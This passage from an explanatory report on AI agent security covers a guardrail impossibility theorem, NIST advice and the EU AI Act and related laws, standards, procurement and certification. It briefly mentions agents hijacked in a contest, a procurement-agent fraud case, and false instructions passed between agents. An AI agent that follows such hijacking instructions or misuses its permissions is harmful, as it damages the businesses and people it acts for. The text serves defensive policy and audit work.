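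The version for real models has another weakness. If short programs can print every forbidden prompt, T is false. Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied in that case because the checker doesn't prove T, but failing to prove a false statement is not a limitation of the checker.

The theorem also gives no failure rate and, as Vassilev acknowledges, no method for finding a successful attack. It doesn't show that every control outside the model must fail. Vassilev counts such controls as guardrails, but a payment service that pays only vendors already on file doesn't need to evaluate the prompt behind a request.

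NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. Better evidence for this advice comes from experiments, such as CAISI's contest, in which participants hijacked agents based on each of the 13 models. Vassilev aims to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have, which is a more realistic goal for a certificate than perfect security.

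### Which duties are legally binding?

The EU AI Act is binding and covers agents, although it has no separate category for them. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

The Act's main security requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment and some critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these requirements in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The table also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements.

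| Duty | Applies from | Does it cover an ordinary invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| AI Act: transparency when AI interacts with people or generates content | 2 August 2026 | Usually |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited flaws | 11 September 2026 | If its maker sells it as software with a network connection |
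| AI Act: high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Usually not |
| Cyber Resilience Act: all product requirements | 11 December 2027 | If its maker sells it as software with a network connection |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among agents. Suppose one agent extracts details from CVs, another ranks the candidates and a third drafts the rejections. The Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system, even if the first agent would be exempt on its own. Adding a recruiter to approve the ranking would not change this. The guidelines are one of the few legal texts that explicitly assess connected agents together, but they are a draft and will not be binding.

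General office agents could also be high-risk. If a provider markets an agent for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would assume that those uses are intended. A customer who turns a general agent into a recruitment tool may take on the provider's duties. AAIF, a foundation for agent technology, points out that the model supplier's compliance doesn't cover an agent that another company builds on the model.

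Systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so it matters whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change. Developers of agents for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems in the recruitment group assess themselves, so high-risk status doesn't always require an outside audit. For cases that do require an outside assessor, the amended Act has a code for assessors of "emerging AI technologies", which mentions agentic AI. The code identifies assessors' areas of competence but doesn't set a test for agents.

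### European standards and enforcement

A provider can gain a "presumption of conformity" by following a European standard that the Commission has approved for this purpose. Authorities then presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have this effect. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft standard on quality management is meant to give the presumption for Article 17 of the Act.

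The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), covers organisational and technical measures for high-risk systems, including defences against attacks specific to AI. Its public consultation ran from 15 May to 14 July. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, allowed delayed AI drafts to skip the final vote if the consultation result was positive. The bodies will address comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain known weaknesses.

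The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also late. Nannini and colleagues report that most of the Act's general technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before the full requirements apply. None of the planned product-specific standards is for AI agents. An agent that runs only as a web service may fall outside the Act.

Data protection law already applies when agents handle personal data. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority warns against combining three things without human oversight: untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. A company should apply this test to a whole team of agents. A research agent that reads the web and a mail agent that can send customer records could each pass alone, but together they combine all three.

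Enforcement of the EU AI Act is at an early stage. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff when its new powers began in August. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Procurement, contracts and insurance

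Voluntary guidance can become binding through a contract. US federal agencies must use NIST's control catalogue for their own systems, and they pass many of its requirements on to suppliers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence procurement and financial supervision. That may take time, since NIST has not yet published control overlays for agents that a buyer could cite.

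The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to include certain security terms in contracts with their technology suppliers. A company that sells a payment agent to a bank may therefore have to accept duties on testing and incident reporting, even if the agent is not high-risk under the AI Act.

Insurance is a less dependable source of security rules. Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are broadly excluding AI, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. Insurers can require certification as a condition of cover, but that requirement doesn't affect companies that can't get cover.

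### Is certification still worthwhile?

Certification is worthwhile because many failures are basic. In the Five Eyes example, the organisation reviewed its procurement agent's permissions only once, at launch. An auditor who asked for records of later reviews would have found none, and might have prevented the fraud without knowing anything about language models. Auditors can also find shared keys, missing logs and unapproved tools this way.

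Certification also avoids duplicated work. If 200 small companies buy the same agent, few of them can afford to hire people to attack it, and the supplier would not want 200 separate inspections. One competent audit can give all of them better evidence than a sales presentation. To define the boundary of the audited system, the supplier must also list its agents, tools and outside services, which is useful even if it fails the audit.

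The main danger is that buyers will assume a certificate covers more than the auditor checked. The auditor could reduce this danger by publishing the model version, the approved tools, the number of tests and failures, and which partner agents the audit left out. The supplier could agree to repeat the relevant tests after a major change and to suspend the certificate if it doesn't. For a team of agents, the tests should cover whole jobs and include attempts to pass false instructions from one agent to another. Buyers can already ask for these terms in their contracts.
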